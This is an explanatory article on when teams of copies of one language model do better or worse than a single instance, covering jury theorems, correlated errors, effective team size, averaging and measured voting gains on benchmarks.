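# When Many Copies of One AI Model Do Better or Worse Than a Single Instance

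## Copies, instances and fair comparisons

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. They are easy to duplicate, so an operator with enough hardware can run thousands of separate sessions of one model at once. Each session is called an instance, or copy. Copies can answer the same question and vote, search for a solution in parallel, discuss, divide a job between them or check one another's work. Some products already use copies in these ways without the user asking. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Fable 5.2 at its higher settings sometimes starts further instances to review its own coding work, and these can account for a large part of a session's cost.

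There is no general answer to whether such a team does better than a single instance. Psychologists who study human groups ran into the same difficulty long ago. *Task performance*, a set of University of Oregon course notes, explains that whether groups outperform individuals depends on the type of task and on how the two are compared. The same is true of copies of a model, with the complication that copies resemble each other far more than people do.

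### What a copy is

Two instances of one model share everything that training put into the weights, but each has its own context, which consists of its instructions, documents, the conversation so far and its own earlier output. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context to a working memory, distinct from the text on which the model trained. Fable 5.2 can hold a million tokens in one context, where tokens are the words or pieces of words that models read and write. If one copy reads a contract, a second copy has no access to it until a person or a program passes the text across.

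Identical copies with identical contexts can still give different answers, because text generation involves chance. The model produces text one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software converts the scores into probabilities, and a random draw, called sampling, picks the next token. That token joins the context and affects every later step, so a small early difference can grow. For example, if one copy starts a proof by induction and another by contradiction, they may end up with different results.

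A setting known as temperature controls how much chance matters. The software divides each score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities, as the programming site Real Python explains. With scores z and temperature T, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), where the sum runs over all tokens j.

If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1, the split becomes about 84 to 16 at 0.5 and about 60 to 40 at 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the more likely token approaches 100%. According to a University of New Mexico tutorial, temperature changes how the model samples from its knowledge, but not the knowledge itself. For a team of copies, this means a higher temperature will make their answers more varied but can't supply a fact that the weights lack.

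Copies of one model often produce different texts from the same prompt, even at temperature 0. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to place Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The responses differed because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server, can change that order. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks. After He rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size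 no longer affected it, all 1,000 responses were identical.

Users of the newest models often can't adjust the temperature. Anthropic instructs them to leave it out of requests to Fable 5.2 and offers an "effort" setting instead, which controls how deeply the model reasons. The preceding version accepts only a temperature of 1.0 or none, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page. So experiments that vary the temperature mostly use open models, and their designs can't always be used with the strongest systems.

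Copies with the same weights can differ only because of chance, the prompt (including settings such as effort), the rest of the context, and the tools they can use. These can matter a good deal. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) separates the model from its "harness", the surrounding software that assembles the context and provides memory and tools. It cites SWE-agent, a coding system whose design showed that a better set of commands can change performance while the model stays the same.

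Still, only some of the four sources of difference add new information. A search tool or a new document does. A prompt that assigns one copy the role of chemist and another the role of critic changes what each attends to, but it gives the "chemist" no extra knowledge of chemistry. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) distinguish personas on one base model from the different knowledge that comes from different training. A mixed team, whose members are different models, has these differences in knowledge, while a team of copies does not.

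Copies given the same prompt, context and tools differ only by chance. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) describes their answers to any fixed question as independent draws from the same distribution. This meets the ideal of independent judges for a single question, but over a whole exam the copies succeed and fail together because the same questions are hard for all of them. If the model has a 90% chance of getting question A right and a 10% chance on question B, nearly every copy will get A right and nearly every copy will get B wrong, although none has seen another's answers.

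### How contributions become one result

In 1972, the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how members' contributions combine. His terms are still standard in social psychology, and Fortuna and Bertalanič apply them to language models. The table gives the four main combination rules, with an everyday example and an AI example of each.

| Rule | Steiner's term | Everyday example | AI example |
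| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The best answer counts | Disjunctive | Friends working on a puzzle | Copies each write a program, and a test suite picks one that works |
| The average counts | Compensatory | Fairgoers guessing the weight of an ox | Copies each estimate a quantity, and software takes the mean |
| The sum counts | Additive | People pulling a load together | Copies each list ideas, and software merges the lists |
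| The weakest link counts | Conjunctive | Climbers on one rope | Copies each handle one step of a software repair, and one bad step ruins it |

Steiner also described a "discretionary" type of task, in which the group chooses its own rule for combining members' contributions. An AI system would fit this type if a coordinating model selected voting, averaging or delegation case by case.

The rule determines what a team could achieve at best. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) defines a group's potential as the result its members would reach if they worked separately and their work were then combined in the ideal way. For puzzle-solving, this potential rises quickly with group size and then flattens. If each member independently has a chance p of finding the solution, the chance that at least one of N members finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 50%, that chance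 is 75% for two members and 87.5% for three, but adding a 21st member to a group of 20 raises it by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

But the group still has to recognise the right answer when a member finds it. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 study by Torrance of three-man US Air Force crews. When the pilot had solved the problem beforehand, the crew failed to adopt his solution one time in ten. When the gunner, who had the lowest status, had solved it, the crew failed to adopt his solution one time in three. Rank doesn't affect the results of a test suite that runs each program, which is a large part of the appeal of coding tasks for teams of copies. Fortuna and Bertalanič class voting as disjunctive too, but a vote returns the most common answer, and only one copy may have found the right one.

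Averaging depends on errors that fall on both sides of the truth. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that the median guess at the weight of an ox was within 0.8% of the real figure, though individual guesses varied widely. If every fairgoer had overestimated the weight by a fifth, more guesses would not have helped. Copies of one model face this risk because they share any bias in the model's weights.

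For additive tasks, the potential of a group of equally strong members grows in proportion to its size if their contributions don't overlap, as when people pull on a rope. Ideas do overlap, and a merged list counts a repeated idea once, so copies that keep making the same suggestions add less than their number implies. Contact between members may not help either. Psychologists compare brainstorming groups with "nominal groups", the same number of people working alone, whose lists the experimenter then merges. The groups that talked hardly ever produced as many ideas, mainly because only one person can speak at a time. Copies that run in parallel without contact are in effect a nominal group.

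In weakest-link tasks, by contrast, adding members adds places to fail. If ten independent steps each succeed 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. A team can reduce this risk if it can match members to steps, as when the best climber leads the hard pitch and fixes the rope for the others. Copies with the same weights gain little from this matching unless their tools or contexts differ.

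Fortuna and Bertalanič stress that these types describe a way of combining work, not fixed properties of a test. For example, ten copies can each solve the same mathematics problem and vote on the answer, or the problem can be split into ten steps with one copy doing each. Using ten copies may well help in the first case and hurt in the second.

### What to compare a team with

Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck give an invented case in which one person pulls 100 kg and a group of four pulls 105 kg. The group beats the individual, but four people should pull far more than that. Any judgment of a team's performance therefore needs a stated baseline, and four baselines matter for AI systems.

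The easiest baseline to beat is the average single run. Researchers who study human groups call beating the average member weak synergy and beating the best member strong synergy; Meslec and Curseu use both terms in *Too close or too far hurts*. Fortuna and Bertalanič had five different models vote across five benchmarks. The team scored 83.2%, about 22 points above its average member, but fell 3 to 4 points short of its strongest member in all ten splits of the data. Reporting only the gain over the average would make the team look like the better choice, but anyone with access to the strongest model would do better to use it alone. Pappu and colleagues found the same shortfall when mixed teams held discussions. On five benchmarks, the teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member, relative to that member's score.

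The best member is an odd baseline for a team of pure copies, because all the copies have the same expected score. One comes out on top only by luck, and nobody can know beforehand which it will be. The baseline is more meaningful when the copies have different contexts. In some of Pappu and colleagues' trials, four copies of one small model ranked fifteen items by their usefulness after a fire on a yacht, and only one copy had the experts' reasoning in its context. Teams in this kind of set-up ranked the items worse than the informed copy did alone, even when the prompts identified that copy.

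Neither baseline accounts for the resources used. In the 1982 review *Group versus individual performance*, the psychologist Gayle Hill distinguished comparisons of a group with an individual, the most competent individual, the pooled responses of separate people, and mathematical models. None of these comparisons measures what one person could have done with the whole group's hours. There is some reason to measure this even for people. In experiments where pairs judged faint visual signals together, they did better than one person, but the Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin* notes that one person who judges repeatedly can match the pair's advantage.

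Five copies of a language model use roughly five times the tokens of one, so a matched comparison lets the single instance use as many tokens as the entire team. When Fortuna and Bertalanič gave one agent five times its usual token allowance, its score on a set of grade-school mathematics problems rose by 12.4 points. Their prompts had asked for the answer before the reasoning, so the extra tokens probably helped more than they normally would, but a gain of that size makes any unmatched comparison suspect. Zhu and Cai raise the same doubt about published multi-agent results more generally.

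Budgets are tricky to match. Two systems with equal token counts can have quite different bills, because Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes. A team whose members read each other's messages does a lot of reading. A very large budget also won't fit in one context, so the single instance has to drop or summarise earlier work, which gives the team an advantage that more tokens can't remove.

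The last baseline is one instance given the same clock time as the team. Copies work simultaneously, while a single instance with five times the tokens may take five times as long. This matters because an answer is sometimes useful only if it comes soon. How much time a team saves depends on the job. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave twenty small programming tasks to teams of up to five copies. When most of the tasks had to wait for earlier ones, the teams finished on average only 1.13 times as fast as one copy, while using 5.83 times the tokens.

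Whether a team of copies beats a single instance can depend on which single instance it is compared with, as an invented example shows. A model sits an exam of 100 questions, and an ordinary run takes two minutes and 10,000 tokens per question. Five copies score 56, 58, 60, 61 and 65, an average of 60, and a vote among them gets 63 right. One instance given 50,000 tokens and ten minutes per question gets 70. The team beats the average run by 3 points, and it beats one instance held to two minutes by about the same margin. It loses by 2 points to its luckiest member, which matters little here. It also loses by 7 to the single instance with the same total token budget, which matters a great deal to whoever pays for the tokens.

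Much of the theory for judging such cases predates language models. Jury theorems, which go back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century, give the conditions under which a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. Researchers have since disagreed about whether a diverse group of problem-solvers can outdo a group of individually better ones, with the social scientist Scott Page the best-known advocate of diversity. Psychologists also disagree about whether human groups have a collective intelligence, a general ability that predicts how well a group will do across many kinds of task.

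## The mathematics of voting and averaging when errors are shared

### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785, is about a group that votes on a question with two options, one of them correct. The number of voters, N, is odd, so there are no ties. The theorem makes two assumptions about the voters. Each has the same chance p of being right, and p is above 50%. Their results are also independent, which means that learning whether one voter was right gives no clue about the others. The chance that the majority is right is then

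P(N) = Σ C(N, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(N − j), where the sum runs over every j greater than N/2

and C(N, j) is the number of ways to pick which j voters are right. For three voters this works out at 3p² − 2p³. If each voter is right 65% of the time, a majority of three is right 71.8% of the time, a majority of five 76.5% and a majority of eleven 85.1%. Condorcet's two conclusions are that this chance rises as the group grows and that it approaches 100%.

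To see why accuracy rises, suppose two voters join a group with an odd number of members. They can change the outcome only if the majority led by one vote. The other votes then cancel out, leaving one deciding vote. The new voters correct the group's answer if that vote was wrong and both of them are right, which has probability (1 − p) × p². They make the answer wrong if that vote was right and both of them are wrong, which has probability p × (1 − p)². The first probability is larger when p is above 50%, so adding voters makes the group more accurate. Below 50% the second is larger, so adding voters makes the group less accurate, and a very large group is almost certainly wrong.

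The chance of a wrong majority falls quickly as voters are added. Fortuna and Bertalanič use Hoeffding's inequality to show that this chance is at most exp(−2N(p − 1/2)²). For N = 101 voters who are each right with probability p = 65%, the bound is about 1%.

Even a group that meets all of Condorcet's conditions will often split its vote. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two of the 20 disagree with the rest in about 61% of cases. A split vote is therefore not in itself a sign that something has gone wrong, but a narrow margin does make the majority less reliable. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only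 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. Under Condorcet's assumptions only the margin matters, so an 8–6 vote is as reliable as a 2–0 vote.

In the theorem, p is the chance of being right on one particular question. Sasahara and colleagues caution that a model's benchmark average is a different quantity, so using it as p is not a reliable way to predict how accurate a team of five copies would be.

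### Common causes

Copies of a model that never see each other's answers can't influence one another, but that doesn't make their votes statistically independent. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann warn against this inference in *Jury Theorems*, their entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Jurors who have all heard the same lying witness will tend to be wrong together, even if they vote in secret. Dietrich and Spiekermann count as common causes any shared evidence, shared influences on how people think (a language, a method, a hypothesis) and shared conditions, such as noise or heat in the room. For copies of a model, the common causes also include the weights and any shared prompt and documents.

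Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989) modeled such dependence simply, with an "opinion leader" who is as accurate as everyone else. Each voter adopts the leader's choice with probability π and otherwise makes an independent judgment. Karge (2026) shows in *Bridging Dependence* that the correlation between two voters' results in this model is π². The two results are linked only if both voters follow the leader, which happens with probability π × π. If each voter follows the leader half the time, the correlation is 0.25.

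Condorcet's second conclusion fails even when the link is much weaker. When the leader is wrong, a voter can be right only by ignoring the leader and then judging correctly, which has a chance of (1 − π) × p. If this is below 50%, a very large group will be wrong whenever its leader is, so it will be right only as often as the leader, and no more often than any single member. With p at 65%, this happens once π exceeds 23%. That threshold corresponds to a correlation between voters of only about 0.05, which matches the figure from Karge's more general condition for this case.

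Other theorists asked how much dependence between voters a large group can tolerate. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the group still approaches certainty of being right if the average correlation between pairs of voters is small enough. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved that a suitable voting rule converges on the truth if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. (Covariance is correlation before adjusting for how much each voter's results vary.) A large society could plausibly meet this condition, because most pairs of citizens have little to do with each other. A team of copies can't meet it, because every copy has the same weights and adding more doesn't lower the average covariance.

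Holding the common causes fixed can save the independence assumption, since voters' remaining differences may well be independent given exactly the same evidence and conditions. But Condorcet's other assumption, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, then becomes harder to defend, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains. Judges may be right in most trials and still be wrong more often than not in trials where a dishonest witness seems honest. They are therefore competent across all trials, where their errors are correlated, but not across trials with the same misleading evidence, where their errors are independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the two assumptions are almost never justified together.

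Copies of a model are an unusually clear example of this dilemma. If they answer separately from the same prompt, their answers to any given question are independent, as the previous section described. But the model may have less than a 50% chance of answering that question correctly.

### Why reported correlations range from zero to nearly one

The correlation between copies follows directly from how much the difficulty of the questions varies. Write p_k for the chance that one copy gets question k right, and p for the average of p_k over the exam. On question k, two copies are both right with a chance of p_k², because their answers to it are independent. Over the whole exam, the chance that both are right on a randomly chosen question is therefore the average of p_k². If the copies were independent across the exam as well, it would be p². The gap between these is the covariance of the two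 copies' results, and

average of p_k² − p² = Var(p_k),

where Var(p_k) is the variance of p_k from question to question. A single right-or-wrong result has a variance of p(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by it gives the correlation:

r = Var(p_k) / (p(1 − p)).

For example, suppose each copy has a 90% chance of being right on half of an exam's two-option questions and a 40% chance on the other half. The average is 65%, and the chance on every question differs from it by 25 percentage points, so the variance is 0.25², or 0.0625. Dividing by 0.65 × 0.35 gives a correlation of 0.27. The correlation would be 0 if all the questions were equally hard, and 1 if the model were certain to get some right and the others wrong.

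Real exams have more than two levels of difficulty. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the spread of p_k with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The correlation is then 1/(α + β + 1). If p_k is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, both parameters are 1 and the correlation is one third.

Papers on language models report very different correlations between separate samples of one model, mostly because they measure different things. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, write that independent sampling has a correlation of zero "by construction", which is true of repeated answers to one fixed question. In their other 2026 paper, Fortuna and Bertalanič report correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for independent answers. The two statements are compatible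 because the second paper measures whether copies are right and wrong on the same questions across a whole benchmark, which is the r derived above.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) also puts the correlation between repeated samples nearer to zero than to one. It considers reasoning that goes wrong at a few critical points and whether different attempts go wrong at different ones, which again is variation within a question. As evidence it cites an experiment in which voting among samples raised a model's score on grade-school mathematics by 17.9 points. This gain shows that attempts at the same problem often differ, but not that the correlation across questions is near zero, since voting can help a good deal even when some questions are hard for every copy. The paper's formula also understates the error rate of a majority vote. At zero correlation, it gives the error rate of m samples as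 the error rate of one sample raised to the power m, which is the chance that every sample fails. If three samples each fail independently 20% of the time, all three fail 0.8% of the time, but a majority fails 10.4% of the time.

Some papers measure agreement, which can be high even when errors are not shared. If a model has a 99% chance of being right on every two-option question, two copies agree about 98% of the time, yet their errors are uncorrelated. In the *Ringelmann Effect* paper, Bertalanič and Fortuna rescale the chance that two copies give the same answer so that 0 means all answers differ and 1 means all are the same. Before the copies exchanged any messages, this figure was about 0.97 on a set of hard multiple-choice questions and 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems with large numbers.

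Researchers can also measure how much correlation remains after accounting for question difficulty. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) does this for a panel of language models labeling pairs of sentences. It sorts 1,000 items into groups by how much the panel disagreed, estimates each judge's typical mistakes, and simulates 10,000 panels per item whose judges make those mistakes independently. If the real panel's majority is less accurate than the simulated ones, its judges share errors that the grouping by difficulty can't explain. For copies sampled separately from one prompt, no correlation would remain if the difficulty of each question were known exactly. With a few broad groups, some would remain because questions within a group still differ in difficulty.

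From here on, r means the correlation across questions, because that is the correlation to use when predicting how a team of copies will score on an exam.

### Effective team size

A common way to express what correlation costs is to ask how many independent members would be as good as the actual team. The answer comes from the variance of an average. Let v be the variance of one copy's result, and consider the share of N copies that are right on a random question. That share is the sum of N results divided by N. The variance of the sum includes N variances of size v and N(N − 1) covariances of size r × v, and dividing the results by N divides the variance by N². So the variance of the share is

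v × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N.

For M independent members it would be v/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective team size:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

The survey statistician Leslie Kish used the same correction in the 1960s, because interviewing ten people in one village yields less information about a country than interviewing ten people in different places. The effective size equals N if r is 0 and falls to 1 if r is 1. For values in between, it levels off at 1/r as the team grows. On the exam above, with a correlation of 0.27, five copies are worth 2.4 independent members, eleven are worth 2.9, and no number of copies is worth more than about 3.6.

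A huge team on this exam gets 50% of the questions right, which is worse than a single copy. Its effective size is three or four, yet three or four independent voters would get somewhat more than 70% right. The two results differ because effective size measures how much the share of correct votes varies around its average. A vote succeeds when that share is above one half, and the variance alone does not determine how often that happens.

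### What a very large vote gets right

The table compares three exams on which a single copy scores 65%. In the first, every question has a p_k of 65%, as in Condorcet's theorem. Exam A is the one described above. In exam B, each copy has a 77.5% chance of answering correctly on four fifths of the questions and a 15% chance on the rest. Exams A and B have the same average and the same correlation, so they have the same effective team sizes.

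| Copies voting | Effective size, exams A and B | All questions at 65% | Exam A: half at 90%, half at 40% | Exam B: 80% at 77.5%, 20% at 15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 71.8% | 66.2% | 70.9% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 76.5% | 65.4% | 74.2% |
| 11 | 2.9 | 85.1% | 62.3% | 78.4% |
| Unlimited | 3.6 | 100% | 50% | 80% |

On exam A, three copies raise accuracy on the easy half from 90% to 97.2% and lower it on the hard half from 40% to 35.2%, for a small net gain. Beyond three, more copies add almost nothing on the easy questions, while each additional copy makes a wrong majority more likely on the hard ones. The score therefore peaks at three copies and then declines. Exam B also has questions on which voting hurts, but a single copy is already wrong on those nearly every time, so voting can lower the score only slightly. In the opinion-leader model, with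 the same average accuracy and the same correlation, a very large group scores 65%, the same as a single voter.

As copies are added to a team, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. A very large team therefore picks the modal answer, the one the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, adding copies only makes the wrong result more certain. As the team grows, its score approaches the share of questions whose modal answer is right. Fortuna and Bertalanič prove this for any number of possible answers, building on work by Chen and colleagues, who in 2024 used a mixture of easy and hard questions to explain why scores can rise and then fall as votes are added.

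When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with well under half of the votes. Suppose a copy solves a mathematics problem 30% of the time and otherwise gives one of seven wrong answers, each 10% of the time. A vote among many copies will then be right, even though most voters are wrong. But if 40% of copies are right and 45% give the same wrong answer, the vote will be wrong. Voting is therefore more likely to succeed on open-ended problems than on yes-or-no questions, provided that errors are spread across different answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, use the term "confabulation consensus" for cases in which several agents give the same faulty reasoning and outvote one that is right.

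How many copies count as "very large" depends on how close the vote is. On a two-option question with a p_k of 90%, a vote of three copies is right 97% of the time. With a p_k of 55%, it takes roughly 270 copies to reach 95%. *Best-of-∞* (2025) tries to approximate the unlimited vote with few samples. Its method uses a Bayes factor, a ratio that measures how strongly the answers so far favour one hypothesis over another, to determine when to stop sampling. This takes fewer samples than fixing the number beforehand, but the target is still the model's modal answer.

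Other models of voting arrive at the same limit. In *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025), each vote goes to the right answer, to a wrong one or to neither. The votes for neither stop mattering as the ensemble grows, and accuracy comes to depend only on how many questions are "deceptive", meaning that they attract more votes for the wrong answer than for the right one. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, study teams of different models whose errors share one hidden factor, such as the difficulty of the question. They assume that the factor follows a bell curve. If each member is right 80% of the time and the hidden correlation is 0.5, their formula gives an unlimited team an error rate of about 12%. That is better than the 20% of a single member, but no rule for combining the answers can bring it lower.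 (Their correlation describes the hidden scores that produce the errors, so it isn't the same number as r.)

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, describe a condition that helps explain why the unlimited team beats its members in that model but loses to them on exam A. The condition, which they call a tendency to competence, is that p_k is at least as likely to lie a given distance above 50% as the same distance below it. For example, a chance of 60% must be at least as common as one of 40%. If this holds and votes are independent once the situation is fixed, larger groups are more reliable, but they don't approach certainty unless p_k is always above 50%.

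Exam A violates the condition, because half of its questions have a p_k of 40% and none have 60%. Whenever a large team splits 60 to 40, then, the minority is right. Someone who knew this could beat the majority vote by siding with the minority in close votes. Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman showed in 1984 that such a rule is more reliable than majority voting for some patterns of correlation. Using it requires knowing how the difficulty of the questions is distributed, which takes a set of similar questions with known answers. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since larger teams still do better on exam B, which also violates it.

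Correlation is still useful for limiting how much voting can change the score. On a two-option question, an unlimited vote moves accuracy from p_k to either 100% or 0%, whichever is nearer. The change is therefore at most the smaller of p_k and 1 − p_k, which is never more than 2p_k(1 − p_k). Averaged over the exam, that last quantity equals 2p(1 − p)(1 − r), so Fortuna and Bertalanič conclude that voting can't move the score further than this from a single copy's score. For exams A and B the bound is 33 points, and the actual changes are a loss of 15 and a gain of 15. With the same average and a correlation of 0.9, the bound would be less than 5 points, so voting wouldn't matter much. A moderate correlation doesn't show whether voting will help or hurt.

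Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. If five voters met Condorcet's conditions and were each right 65% of the time, a unanimous vote would be right about 96% of the time. When five copies agree unanimously on a question from exam A, they are right only about 89% of the time. They are unanimously wrong on 3.9% of questions, over seven times as often as the independent voters would be. Sasahara and colleagues note that a user can't tell from the votes alone whether a unanimous answer is right or wrong. This is a problem for any system that treats the approval of several copies as a safeguard.

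### Averages

When copies estimate a quantity, their answers can be combined by averaging, and the effect of shared errors is easier to predict. Suppose that copies estimate the number of buses in a large city. People usually measure errors on such questions in powers of ten, so that an error of 0.3 means the estimate is too high by a factor of 2 and an error of 0.6 means a factor of 4. Let each copy's error be b + s, where b is the model's bias on this question, the same for every copy, and s is a chance deviation that averages zero and has a variance of σ². The deviations of different copies are independent. The error of the team's average is then b plus the average of the N deviations. Squaring it gives three terms:

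b² + 2b × (average deviation) + (average deviation)².

The middle term is zero on average, because the deviations are as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it on balance. The last term is on average σ²/N. So

expected squared error = b² + σ²/N.

If a model's estimates have a bias of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in base-10 log units, one copy has an expected squared error of 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45. Averaging five copies reduces this to 0.378, and averaging an unlimited number reduces it to 0.36. The typical estimate is then off by a factor of about 4, compared with about 4.7 for one copy. Using the median instead of the mean doesn't remove the bias, because the median of many copies approaches the median of the model's own distribution of answers, regardless of the true value.

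A model can have a large bias on every question and none overall. Suppose it overestimates by 0.6 on half the questions of a test and underestimates by 0.6 on the other half. Its errors average zero across the test, but averaging more copies can't bring the squared error below 0.36 on any question. Fortuna and Bertalanič likewise distinguish a model's overall bias from its bias on individual items.

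Effective team size works as a guide in this example. Across the test, the bias contributes 0.36 to the variance of a copy's error and chance contributes 0.09, so two copies' errors have a correlation of 0.36/0.45, or 0.8. Five copies have an effective size of 1.19, and dividing 0.45 by 1.19 gives 0.378, the same result as before. An unlimited number have an effective size of 1.25, and 0.45/1.25 is 0.36. The method works here because the squared error of an average depends only on variances and covariances when the overall bias is zero. If the model also tended to err in one direction over the whole test, that part of the error would have to be added separately. Effective team size failed to predict the scores on exams A and B because a vote has a threshold at one half.

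There is another way to split up the error of an average, which Scott Page named the diversity prediction theorem. Let the estimates be x_1 to x_N, their mean m and the truth t. Each estimate's error can be written as

x_i − t = (x_i − m) + (m − t).

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term drops out, because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. After rearranging,

(m − t)² = average of (x_i − t)² − average of (x_i − m)².

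The team's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the diversity of their estimates, where diversity means the variance around the team's mean. If the truth is 100 and three members guess 80, 100 and 150, the mean is 110, so the team's squared error is 100. This equals the members' average squared error, about 967, minus their diversity, about 867.

The theorem is an identity that holds for any set of numbers, so it requires no assumptions about independence or competence. It implies that the squared error of an average is never larger than the average squared error of its members. Voting has no such guarantee, as exam A shows. However, the theorem does not guarantee that a team will do better than its best member or than one instance with a matched budget.

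Under the theorem, more diversity means less error if the members' own errors stay the same, but a change that increases diversity can also increase those errors. Suppose that someone raises the temperature of the copies that estimate the number of buses, and that this doubles their spread from 0.3 to 0.6 and leaves the bias at 0.6. With very many copies, diversity rises from 0.09 to 0.36, but the members' average squared error rises by the same amount, from 0.45 to 0.72, so the team's squared error stays at 0.36. With only five copies, the team's squared error rises from 0.378 to 0.432.

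Diversity helps if it comes from biases that differ. If one model's bias on a question is +0.6 and another's is −0.4, averaging many copies of both in equal numbers gives a bias of +0.1 and a squared error of 0.01. Averaging copies of the better model alone would never bring the squared error below 0.16.

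## Measured gains from voting and averaging among copies

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed voting among separate answers from one language model, a method they called self-consistency. Each copy writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the vote counts only the final answers. In *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024), Junyou Li and colleagues reported further gains from sampling and voting. The same year, Lingjiao Chen and colleagues published *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?*, the study of rising and falling scores from the previous section.

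### Votes among copies of 13 open models

In September 2026, Fortuna and Bertalanič published measurements on 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. They generated about 68 million responses, with teams of up to 30 copies. The five question sets cover grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), similar problems with larger numbers (GSM-Hard), competition mathematics (MATH-500), difficult multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU-Hard) and school science (ARC-Challenge). The table gives averages over the 13 models. Coverage is the share of questions that at least one of the 30 copies got right.

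| Question set | One copy | Vote of 30 copies | Coverage of 30 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 34.3% | 34.3% | 54.4% |
| GSM-Hard | 18.0% | 19.1% | 28.9% |
| MATH-500 | 29.7% | 32.1% | 47.1% |
| MMLU-Hard | 52.4% | 52.9% | 67.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.1% | 83.7% | 88.4% |

Voting added about a point or less on four of the sets and 2.4 points on competition mathematics, while coverage rose by 5 to 20 points. On a fifth of the grade-school problems, at least one copy had the right answer but the vote selected a wrong one.

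More than four fifths of the panel's small total gain came from two models, which improved by 7.2 and 2.8 points. The other eleven each scored within 1 point of a single copy.

The correlations r ranged from 0.53 to 0.97, as the previous section reported, and averaged 0.78 across models and question sets. With each model's correlation averaged over the five sets, 30 copies had an effective size of 1.07 to 1.53. Voting gains stayed within the previous section's limit, 2p(1 − p)(1 − r), for all 65 pairs of model and question set. The gains available to a very large team averaged only 11 to 21% of that limit.

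Fortuna and Bertalanič also tested whether a vote among separate copies is more than repeated draws from the model's own distribution of answers. They pooled up to 90 answers per question from the 30-copy teams, drew answers at random from each pool and held simulated votes. They then compared the simulated scores with those of real teams, using separate runs for every team size below 30. Across 650 combinations of model, question set and team size, the two scores differed by 0.48 points on average. The largest differences were on competition mathematics, where the real vote counted different ways of writing the same answer as one and the simulation didn't. This is good evidence for the theory, and it means that someone considering a large voting team can run one copy a few dozen times on sample questions and simulate the team's votes.

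Voting looks even worse when compared with a single copy given the same total token budget. On the grade-school problems, five voting copies scored 34.1%, slightly below a single copy, while one copy with five times its usual tokens gained the 12.4 points mentioned in the first section.

### Reasoning before answering

The eleven models that gained almost nothing from voting had to give their final answer first and a short explanation after it. In one problem, a house at 12 degrees has to reach 32 degrees, and each log on the fire adds 5. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answered 6 logs, then correctly calculated in its explanation that 20 / 5 = 4. When a model gives its answer within a few tokens, few random choices can make the copies differ. On the difficult multiple-choice questions, 30 copies of the small model Qwen 2.5 7B gave an average of only 1.1 distinct answers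 per question.

The two models with larger gains, gpt-oss-20b and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, reason before they answer, regardless of the prompt. A long chain of reasoning can go wrong in many places, so copies that make mistakes may reach different wrong answers, while copies that reason correctly reach the same one. The average correlation was 0.66 for these two models and 0.81 for the others. Fortuna and Bertalanič used the pooled answers to predict an average voting gain of 3.4 points for these two models and 0.2 points for the others.

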